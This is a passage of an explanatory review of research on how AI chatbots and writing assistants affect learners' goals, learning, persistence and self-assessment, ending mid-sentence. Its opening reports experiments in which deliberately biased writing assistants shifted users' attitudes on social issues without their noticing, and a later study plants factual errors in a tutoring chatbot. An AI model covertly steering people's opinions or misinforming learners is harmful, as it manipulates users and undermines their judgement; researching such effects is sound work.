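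*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026) found a similar shift in attitudes on several political issues in a larger pair of experiments, with 2,582 participants. The issues included standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most users didn't notice the influence, and The Transmitter reports that neither warning them beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards made a difference.

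Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in all these experiments, and the assistants that Jakesch and Bhat studied interrupted people as they wrote. A chatbot that waits for a request may have less influence. The researchers also measured opinions and topics rather than goals, though choosing what an essay will argue is a large part of setting its goal. A writer can drift from the benefits of social media to its harms in a few minutes, and Nadia could similarly drift from trying to understand word problems to ticking off chapters.

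### Signs of a replaced goal

Bhat's findings show that feeling in control doesn't prove a goal is still the learner's own, and neither does writing the final version oneself. Even a personal reason is weak evidence, because participants often accepted a suggestion first and then supported it with examples from their own lives.

The following questions are more useful, though they are inferences from this research and not a tested scale.

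| Question | Suggests that Nadia discovered her goal | Suggests that the plan replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the change? | Something she knew from elsewhere, such as her last test | An option in the chatbot's reply |
| What did she ask it to change? | What the plan is meant to achieve | Its timing, length or layout |
| What happened to her first aim? | She made it more precise or gave it up for a reason | She stopped thinking about it |
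| Can she state the goal with the chat closed? | Yes, and she could use it to reject a good-looking plan | She can only describe the plan |
| Would a different first answer have led her to the same goal? | Probably | Probably not |

Nadia can check the last of these by starting a new chat. If she gets a plan built around past exam papers, she can see whether she steers it back toward word problems or starts adjusting the new plan instead. She could also write one sentence about what she wants before her first message. "I want to understand word problems" is a poor specification, but it would let her notice later that the plan had almost dropped them. Some learning tools ask students for such a sentence.

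A written goal can also hold Nadia back if she treats it as final, because she may learn something from the first plan that should change her goal. A replacement goal isn't always worse, either. If she is weak in all nine chapters, the chatbot's even coverage may serve her better. But she would need to compare the two goals to find out, and in the second version she never does.

### Testing who should set the goal

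If seeing an answer can replace a learner's goal, it seems sensible to have her set goals first. Urgo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Goal-setting on Learning during Information Seeking with Generative AI*, tested goal-setting with 120 American adults who used a chatbot to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half took notes in an ordinary text box. The other half used a "Subgoal Manager" to break the task into subgoals and take notes under each. They had to write at least three subgoals before starting, and a video told them to include an action, the information they needed, a way to recognise success and a rough time limit. In both groups, some participants also saw web results related to the chatbot's latest answer.

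Everyone took a test of 18 multiple-choice questions before the task, straight after it and a week later. Urgo and colleagues measured learning by the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who rises from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5, because she has covered half the distance to a perfect score.

People with the Subgoal Manager had significantly higher gains on the test straight after the task, but not a week later, when 107 participants took it again. They pasted less into their notes and found the task harder. They asked the chatbot for more examples and more comparisons between concepts, and asked it less often what they should learn. Setting subgoals therefore seems to have led them to do more of the planning themselves. Setting the subgoals took about five minutes, and after that they spent no longer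 on the task than the other participants.

However, the Subgoal Manager also organised people's notes, came with advice on writing good subgoals and gave them extra time to think about the topic. Any of these could have produced the gain. People learned more in the short run when they had subgoals and a tool for managing them, but no group received subgoals from the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that people had to write the subgoals themselves. Urgo and colleagues do mention an earlier study with a search engine in which people learned most when they had the tool and set their own subgoals.

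In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) compared self-written with AI-written goals. They had 470 American adults write a reflection on the past year, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group wrote three personal goals based on their reflections. The other group retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, so that both groups did some typing.

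People cared less about the AI's goals than about their own, although the AI's goals scored much higher for quality. Another AI model rated every goal from 1 to 5 for being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The AI's goals averaged 4.69 and the participants' own goals 3.70, and human raters who scored a sample of 90 found a similar gap.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals |
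|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the goals were theirs (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Confidence in achieving them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two of the three within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned after two weeks. By then, those with AI-written goals felt hardly any more ownership of those goals than on the first day. People with little general confidence in their abilities suffered most, and Chi and colleagues think these people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

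Chi and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the loss of ownership. That is plausible, but ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, and the study didn't vary ownership separately. The AI chose the goals as well as wording them, so some may have suited people less, which would reduce both ownership and action. The 26-point gap in action is also based on self-reports, and people can more easily say they acted on a vague goal such as "get healthier" than on one with a number and a deadline.

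AI help seems to do less harm when people choose their own goals. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked British and American employees to set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked their goals through with an AI coach, another answered written questions on the same topics, and a third had no help. All three groups chose their own goals. Of the 517 people who started, 323 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

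After two weeks, progress averaged 3.45 out of 7 with the coach, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no help. The coach was significantly better than no help but not than the questions. It led to much more specific goals but didn't measurably change how committed people were or how well the goals fitted their own interests and values. Its clearest advantage over the questions was that people felt more accountable to someone for their progress.

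The coaching conversations also changed what some people aimed for. Although the task was to set career goals, 70 of the 107 people with the coach included at least one goal from another part of life. These 70 reported a closer fit between their goals and their interests and values than the people who set only career goals. Talking to the coach may have helped them discover what they wanted. But people with clear personal priorities may also have been more likely to bring them up, and Schimpf and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

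None of these trials shows whether students learn more when they set their own goals than when an AI sets them. Chi and colleagues varied who wrote the goals, but they measured motivation and action rather than learning. Urgo and colleagues did measure learning, but the AI never wrote the goals in their trial. Personal goals also differ from goals in coursework, where a student may work hard toward a goal she didn't set because her teacher will mark the result.

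## What happens to learning when the AI does the work?

A student who gets a better mark with a chatbot's help may or may not have learned more than she would have alone. To find out, researchers have to test her without it. Several teams have done this in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. They often report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

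### Better essays, but no more knowledge

In 2023, Fan, Tang and colleagues asked 117 university students to write an essay in English, their second language, about education in 2035 (*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, 2024). The students had two hours to read the source texts and write a draft, all with the same basic tools. They then had an hour to revise it under one of four conditions, assigned at random. Thirty-five could ask ChatGPT (version 4.0) for advice, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 had software that commented on matters such as grammar, originality and structure, and 30 had no extra help.

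Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about two points more than those in each of the other groups, including the one with the human expert. Within a day, the students retook a test on AI in education and took another on AI in healthcare, which measured whether they could transfer their knowledge to another field. The four groups did about equally well on both tests and reported similar levels of enjoyment and effort.

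The essay scores may partly reflect ChatGPT's writing. Fan and colleagues had set it up to give advice without writing the essay, but they noticed some students pasting in its example sentences to satisfy the marking guide.

The equal test scores are weak evidence about learning. Students had ChatGPT only for the last of three hours, after they had done most of their reading, so it had little chance to affect what they knew. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference. But the trial gives no sign that the ChatGPT users learned less than the other students.

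### The case for "metacognitive laziness"

Fan and colleagues are nevertheless best known for warning about metacognitive laziness. They define it as learners depending on AI assistance, offloading metacognitive work to it, and connecting their own planning, monitoring and evaluation less effectively to the task.

They based this on records of students' clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements, which they sorted into seven processes. For example, they classed opening the instructions or the marking guide as orientation, or working out what the task requires. They counted how often each process occurred and calculated how likely each was to follow each of the others.

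ChatGPT users tended to cycle between consulting ChatGPT, rewriting and evaluating. Students without extra help moved more often between rewriting, the source texts and the instructions. Those with a human expert also returned to the texts more often while rewriting, and moved more often between the instructions and evaluation. Fan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT may have taken over some of the regulation that students would otherwise have done.

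The counts don't fit this conclusion well. During revision, ChatGPT users consulted the instructions and marking guide more than students with no extra help, and the two groups did not differ significantly in planning or monitoring. ChatGPT users were also more likely to plan before going back to the texts. Students with the checking software evaluated their work significantly more than the group without help, but ChatGPT users and students with a human expert did not.

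The records also can't show what a student was thinking while she used ChatGPT. If she asked whether her second paragraph met the marking guide's criteria, she was helping to evaluate her work, but the researchers would have counted this only as an interaction with ChatGPT. They treated conversations with the human expert the same way, so this affects the comparison with unaided students more than the comparison with the expert's group.

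ChatGPT users did as well as the other participants on the transfer test. Fan and colleagues also cite this test in support of the view that people learn better when they regulate their own learning. But if ChatGPT users had stopped regulating their learning, and this mattered for transfer, they should have done worse.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness. The Metacognitive Laziness Scale did not appear until 2026. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, finds the concept useful but is sceptical of the experiment's design. Downes dismisses motivation and metacognitive laziness as vague and unmeasurable. This goes too far, because Fan and colleagues measured motivation with a widely used questionnaire.

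Other researchers have overstated the trial's finding. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Aysa Fan (2026), who was not one of the trial's authors, writes that the ChatGPT group monitored itself less, although the trial found no significant difference in monitoring. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that frequent use of AI can foster metacognitive laziness and that offloading can reduce intrinsic motivation. But students in the trial used ChatGPT for one hour, and their motivation was no lower than that of the other participants. The trial is better treated as a source of the hypothesis that AI makes students lazy than as evidence for it.

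### Learning a new programming library

The loss was clearer when people had an AI system from the start of learning something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, but the assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4o, made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

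Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that printed each second while other parts of the program kept running, and code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had the assistant, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

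The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65% (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, but they describe it as 17%, and Anthropic repeats that figure in its summary.

Participants with the AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. But everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

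The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had to deal with more errors during the tasks. The median was three errors in that group, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes, but others required people to understand how Trio works. For example, one warning appeared when a programmer started an operation but forgot to make the program wait for it.

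This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type and did not test whether the errors caused the learning. If they are right, the people who used AI to write code missed practice at a skill they would need to check AI-written code.

The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it can't show what people would have remembered a month later. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, and they didn't need Trio for their jobs. An employee who expected to use it every day might have asked more questions about how it worked.

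The trial also shows how hard it is to keep a comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to study how people worked with the assistant, and they identified six patterns.

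| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
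| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code-writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. This doesn't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood similar libraries may have found it easier to ask good questions about concepts. The groups are also tiny, with the highest average coming from two people.

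In the last row, poor understanding could easily have caused both the heavy use of AI and the low score. Someone who doesn't understand Trio will write more faulty code and need more help to fix it.

The four people who relied on the AI to check and fix their code scored lower than the four who had it write everything. If these ways of using the AI caused the difference, delegating the checking might harm learning more than delegating the writing, but four people in each group are far too few to show this.

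People who retyped the assistant's code did about as well on the quiz as those who pasted it in, so retyping didn't seem to help by itself. The two people with the highest average came closer to what Yan and Gašević recommend, which is to work on the AI's output until you understand it.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger group on material that most participants had learned years earlier. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test.

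In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and solution in advance, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up. The other two experiments followed a similar plan, and each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

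| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group vs others | Skipped: AI group vs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% vs 74% | 20% vs 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet this threshold by copying answers. The rule therefore excluded about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the comparison group lost more of its weaker participants.

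They fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and basing the exclusions on those. This time they excluded about 12% of each group. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (d = 0.20), and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI reduces persistence therefore comes largely from the reading experiment, where the group with AI skipped 8% of questions and the other group 1%. Answers given in under five seconds, too little time to read the text, also counted as skips.

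In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who used it mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that the harm falls mainly on people who ask for direct answers, although they say the relationship isn't necessarily causal.

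The remaining 12% had access to the AI but reported not using it, so they worked much as the comparison group did. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in that group. The most likely explanation is that people who ignored the AI were more able or more motivated to begin with. If so, those who asked for answers were probably less able or motivated, and would have done worse even without the AI. The groups had similar scores on the three problems at the start, but those problems were too easy to reveal much difference among people who were good at fractions.

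Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI could weaken persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that working alone takes too long, and people who never struggle with a problem may not discover what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation. A simpler possibility is that people without AI had just practised a dozen problems and people with it had practised fewer. Losing the AI without warning may also have annoyed people who were being paid the same whether they tried or not. The test came right after the AI was removed, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

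### A semester of mathematics

A school trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) lasted longer. According to a review of research on AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford University, about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used an ordinary chatbot interface based on GPT-4. A second used a version of the same model that drew on guidance from teachers to give hints without giving away the answers. A third group had no AI.

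According to Aysa Fan, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who had no AI, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which they took without the chatbot. These are relative differences, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the others would have averaged about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was helping.

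Students with the restricted chatbot did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students without AI. This is stronger evidence than the usage patterns above that the kind of help matters, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two chatbots at random. But the restricted version both held back answers and added teachers' guidance, so the trial can't show which of the two prevented the loss. And despite their gains in practice, these students did no better on the exam than students without AI.

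A loss in learning can also appear weeks after the work is finished. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Barcaui in which 85 Brazilian business undergraduates prepared a presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or with traditional study resources. The students who used ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. They reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, against 5.8 for the others, so they may have learned less because they studied for less time.

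### Trials that found no loss

Walker and colleagues' November 2026 review covers 52 papers that they consider to have strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in a March version. Of the 52, 42 are about tools for students. The review doesn't include the trials by Fan, Shen and Liu and their colleagues, so it offers largely separate evidence.

They conclude that AI looks more promising as a study aid, for example to explain an unfamiliar idea, than as a way to get assignments done. However, results are inconsistent for both uses. Some of the favourable trials measured what students could do after they lost access to the AI.

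In one of these, by Contractor and Reyes (2026), 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations according to Aysa Fan, and kept most of that advantage a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft text wrote better essays while they had it, but lost the advantage when they had to write one alone. Those who had used it for explanations kept more of their gains. As in the Trio trial, the students chose how to use the AI.

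Contractor and Reyes's results may differ from those of Bastani and colleagues because the AI replaced different things. For someone new to a topic, a chatbot's explanation replaces a textbook or web page and may be clearer. A student who already has practice problems can use the chatbot to avoid doing them. The trials also differed in age group, subject and length, so this is only one possible explanation.

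Larger school trials have also had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 used an AI tutor in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks and gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils with standard lessons. However, they worked in pairs toward goals that their teachers had set, and discussed the work as a class, so the AI may not account for the whole gain. Among 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, those who had an AI tutor while practising mathematics answered fewer questions and learned no more overall than those without one.

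Some workers also seem to learn from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. It also reports a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, who later did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their work was more often either good or poor. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

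Most of the new studies in the review took place outside schools, and many were short. Walker and colleagues drew mainly on papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and they used a language model for much of the first screening, which may have discarded some relevant studies. They found no evidence on whether learning gains from AI last beyond the short term.

### What records of ordinary use can show

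Trials usually involve at most a few thousand people in a setting arranged for the study, while AI companies have records of millions of real conversations. Aysa Fan argues that the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict only because they measure different things. Company records show people using abilities they mostly already have, while trials show whether people are developing new ones. Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap", where the stock is the skill people already have.

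Anthropic found that students asked directly for an answer in about 47% of conversations, but we can't tell from this what those students could do afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to connect each student's conversations to tests taken without AI, and Fan found no study that had done this on a large scale for general-purpose chatbots.

Fan also shows that even linking conversations directly to marks may not establish how AI use affects learning. In a public dataset of 181 university students, scores were much higher on assignments, where students could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so Fan doesn't attribute the difference to AI.

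Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), whose study is included in Walker and colleagues' review, found a better comparison in 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a website for practising mathematics. Some of its problems are only text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others include graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

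Researchers can compare the two kinds of problem within the same period, so disruptions that affected all of mathematics teaching are unlikely to explain the result. But the study includes no direct observations of chatbot use, and something else may have changed for text problems alone. It is still the best evidence here that ordinary, unsupervised use of AI has reduced what students learn from practice.

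Yao looked for similar evidence among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao couldn't see who used AI either, so looked for signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

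This relationship was weaker and not statistically significant among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, people whose practice had shifted further toward the AI-like style tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI instead of practising, leaving those who use it to support their practice.

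But a programmer who is getting better will also solve more problems on the first attempt and need fewer corrections. That could explain why a shift in this direction went with better contest results, even if AI played no part. Growing skill alone doesn't easily explain the slower progress of ordinary users.

### What the trials changed

None of these trials shows what happens when an AI system sets the goal, because the researchers set it themselves. Fan and colleagues chose the essay topic and supplied the marking guide, Shen and Tamkin wrote the programming tasks, and Liu and colleagues picked the problems. The comparison that matters for Ruth and Omar would give both students a chatbot that could write the whole essay, but only one of them would have to decide what the essay should argue. Trials that give AI to one group and withhold it from another can't separate the effect of making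 that decision from the effect of doing the writing.

The trials also do not cleanly separate evaluation from the rest of the work. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, the website showed the correct solution after a wrong answer whether or not people had AI, so nobody depended entirely on their own judgement. Programmers in the Trio trial could run their code to see whether it worked. The trials are therefore mainly evidence about handing over execution, though participants decided for themselves how much of it to hand over.

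Aysa Fan distinguishes the kind of help researchers assign from the thinking a learner ends up doing. A learner whose assistant gives complete answers can ignore them or study them closely. Among the experiments Fan reviewed, three assigned the kind of help at random, and none assigned who did the thinking. Averages for everyone with access therefore combine learners who ignored the help with those who studied it. If some participants in Liu and colleagues' second experiment ignored the AI, for example, the six-point gap may understate the effect on those who used it.

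One of the three experiments comes closer to testing what happens when learners hand over only the evaluation. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 adults practise empathic communication while an AI system evaluated their attempts and guided them. According to Fan, the participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a far larger change than any of the losses described above. Letting an AI judge their work may therefore do little harm to learners who still do the work themselves, and may help them a great deal. But people who have become better at writing empathic replies may still be poor judges of whether a reply is good, especially one an AI wrote for them.

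## How well do people judge work that an AI helped them do?

A student who finishes an assignment with a chatbot has to judge her own performance, including whether she could repeat it alone, and the accuracy of the chatbot's work. She can get one of these judgements right and the other wrong. For example, she may know that she understands little about 1914 but still believe every date in her essay, or she may catch a wrong date but still overrate her grasp of the period.

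### Bias and sensitivity

Psychologists assess both judgements by comparing people's confidence with their results. Calibration is how closely the two match. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, gives the standard example: perfectly calibrated people who report 70% confidence across a set of answers get about 70% of them right.

Bias is a person's average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, so a positive bias means overconfidence. Sensitivity is the extent to which someone feels surer when right than when wrong. Researchers often measure it with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

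Suppose Ruth, Omar and Kit answer the same four questions, and each gets the first two right and the last two wrong.

| | Q1 (right) | Q2 (right) | Q3 (wrong) | Q4 (wrong) | Average confidence | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 87.5% | +37.5 points | 1 |
| Omar | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kit | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 75% | +25 points | 0.75 |

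Ruth is badly overconfident, but if she has time to recheck two answers, she can tell from her confidence ratings which two to choose. Omar knows his overall score but doesn't know which answers to recheck. Kit's AUC is 0.75 because he rated the right answer above the wrong one in three of the four possible pairs.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) cautions that sensitivity depends partly on how good people are at the task itself. A strong group and a weak one may therefore differ in AUC even if their self-knowledge is the same.

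### Seventeen out of twenty

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 American adults 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had GPT-4o in a chat window beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. At the end they estimated how many problems they had solved. On average, they estimated 16.5 but scored 13.0.

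Their confidence in individual answers was also a weak indicator of whether those answers were right. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, and the average AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Participants may have misjudged their own scores partly because they misjudged ChatGPT. They thought it would solve nearly 18 of the 20 problems alone, but it averaged 13.65. (The 18 is approximate because a few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20.) About 59% described relying heavily on the chatbot, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. For someone who works that way, estimating their own score is much the same as estimating ChatGPT's.

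This first study had no comparison group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. Those people had also overestimated themselves, but their bias was about half as large in the statistical model.

The second study recruited both groups at the same time and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

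| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, people with AI overestimated themselves by no more than people without it. This is the better comparison, and it doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, or the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, which says the research shows that AI widens the gap between estimated and actual performance. The second study shows that people are overconfident about hard logic problems, and that they remain overconfident when a chatbot raises their scores.

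AI did change who was overconfident. Normally, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves much more than people who do well, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In both studies, modelling showed this effect among people without AI but no clear sign of it among people with AI. This may be partly because ChatGPT users' scores clustered around 13 or 14, so there were smaller differences in skill for people to be unaware of. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware. Even with AI, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did.

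Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the questionnaire recorded only what people said they knew. People who overrate their logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI. Participants who worked without AI didn't fill in this questionnaire, so the studies can't show whether the pattern has anything to do with using AI.

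The GPT-4o version used in these studies dates from May 2024 and solved about 68% of the problems on its own. A current model would probably solve nearly all of them, in which case an estimate of 17 would be too low. The size and even the direction of the bias may therefore depend on which model people use. The weak sensitivity is less likely to disappear by itself.

### Predicting what one can do alone

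Fernandes's participants judged work they had done with AI, but a student preparing for an exam has to judge what she can do without it. Easy practice with AI might mislead her. Earlier research on hints and similar help found that people can mistake the help for their own ability.

*AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026) looked for this mistake in an experiment on learning statistics. After a recorded or live lecture, students worked on practice problems under one of three randomly assigned conditions: AI available throughout, AI available only after a delay, or no AI. They then predicted their scores on a test without help and took the test.

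Students who always had AI predicted significantly lower test scores than those who never had it, while the delayed group's predictions did not differ significantly from those of the students without AI. Practising with AI harmed test performance, so the students who always had it were right to expect lower scores. Ballotti did not find the overconfidence that earlier work had reported. The students may have noticed how much of the practice they had left to the AI.

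Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, found little overconfidence either. They had 704 British adults practise fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone and four had a chatbot, which in three of those groups had extra features meant to discourage people from asking for answers. Every group slightly underestimated its test score, and the groups did not differ significantly in prediction accuracy or AUC.

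But the chatbot in that experiment gave complete answers only when asked, and fewer than 40% of the people given the version without the extra features ever asked for one. Most therefore did much of the arithmetic themselves and could see how well they did. Adults also know from school roughly how good they are at fractions, whereas students meeting a new topic have no past experience with it to go on.

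Other results are less reassuring. Maier and colleagues note that in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did not recognise that they had learned less. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of support in a second-level computing course. Generative AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, but the students who used it had the worst quiz results of the three groups.

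Experienced workers, too, can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed they had been about 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower. People can finish a task with AI and still misjudge whether it saved them time.

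*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes self-monitoring and calibration. The results of the experiments above are more mixed. They suggest that people may judge themselves reasonably well when they can see how much of the work was theirs, but nobody has yet directly varied how easily people can see this.

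### Clear goals, fewer visible checks

The second judgement, whether the output is right, matters even to someone who has nothing to learn from the task. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of this judgement in 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. An automated tool recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation.

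In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as an app, a document or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave more direction and did less visible checking.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
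| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

People who say clearly what they want do not necessarily check whether they got it. The lower rates of checking are also a little surprising, because people generally checked far more in conversations where they refined the work. They were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in those conversations as in others, though longer conversations also give people more chances to do so.

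One possible explanation is that people treat a polished document as finished because it looks finished. Another is that they check it in ways the chat doesn't show. Anthropic points out that users might run the code, test the app or show the draft to a colleague. Running code is a better check than asking Claude whether it is correct. Some artifacts, such as the layout of a web page, also contain few facts to check.

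The categories may miss some evaluation. A user who writes "make the buttons bigger" has compared the result with what she wanted, but her request would count as refinement, not as a check. As the Sydney journals suggest, people seem more likely to notice when an output isn't what they wanted than when it isn't true.

Those journals also recorded how confident students were in their evaluations. Students were less confident when they saw minor flaws in an output than when they rated one as perfect. Shakiba and Chaffey found that confidence averaged 4.6 out of 5 in the five cases where students reported a serious error. Because nobody established which outputs were correct, these ratings can't measure the students' bias or sensitivity.

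### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

To measure how often learners catch mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and web search available to them.

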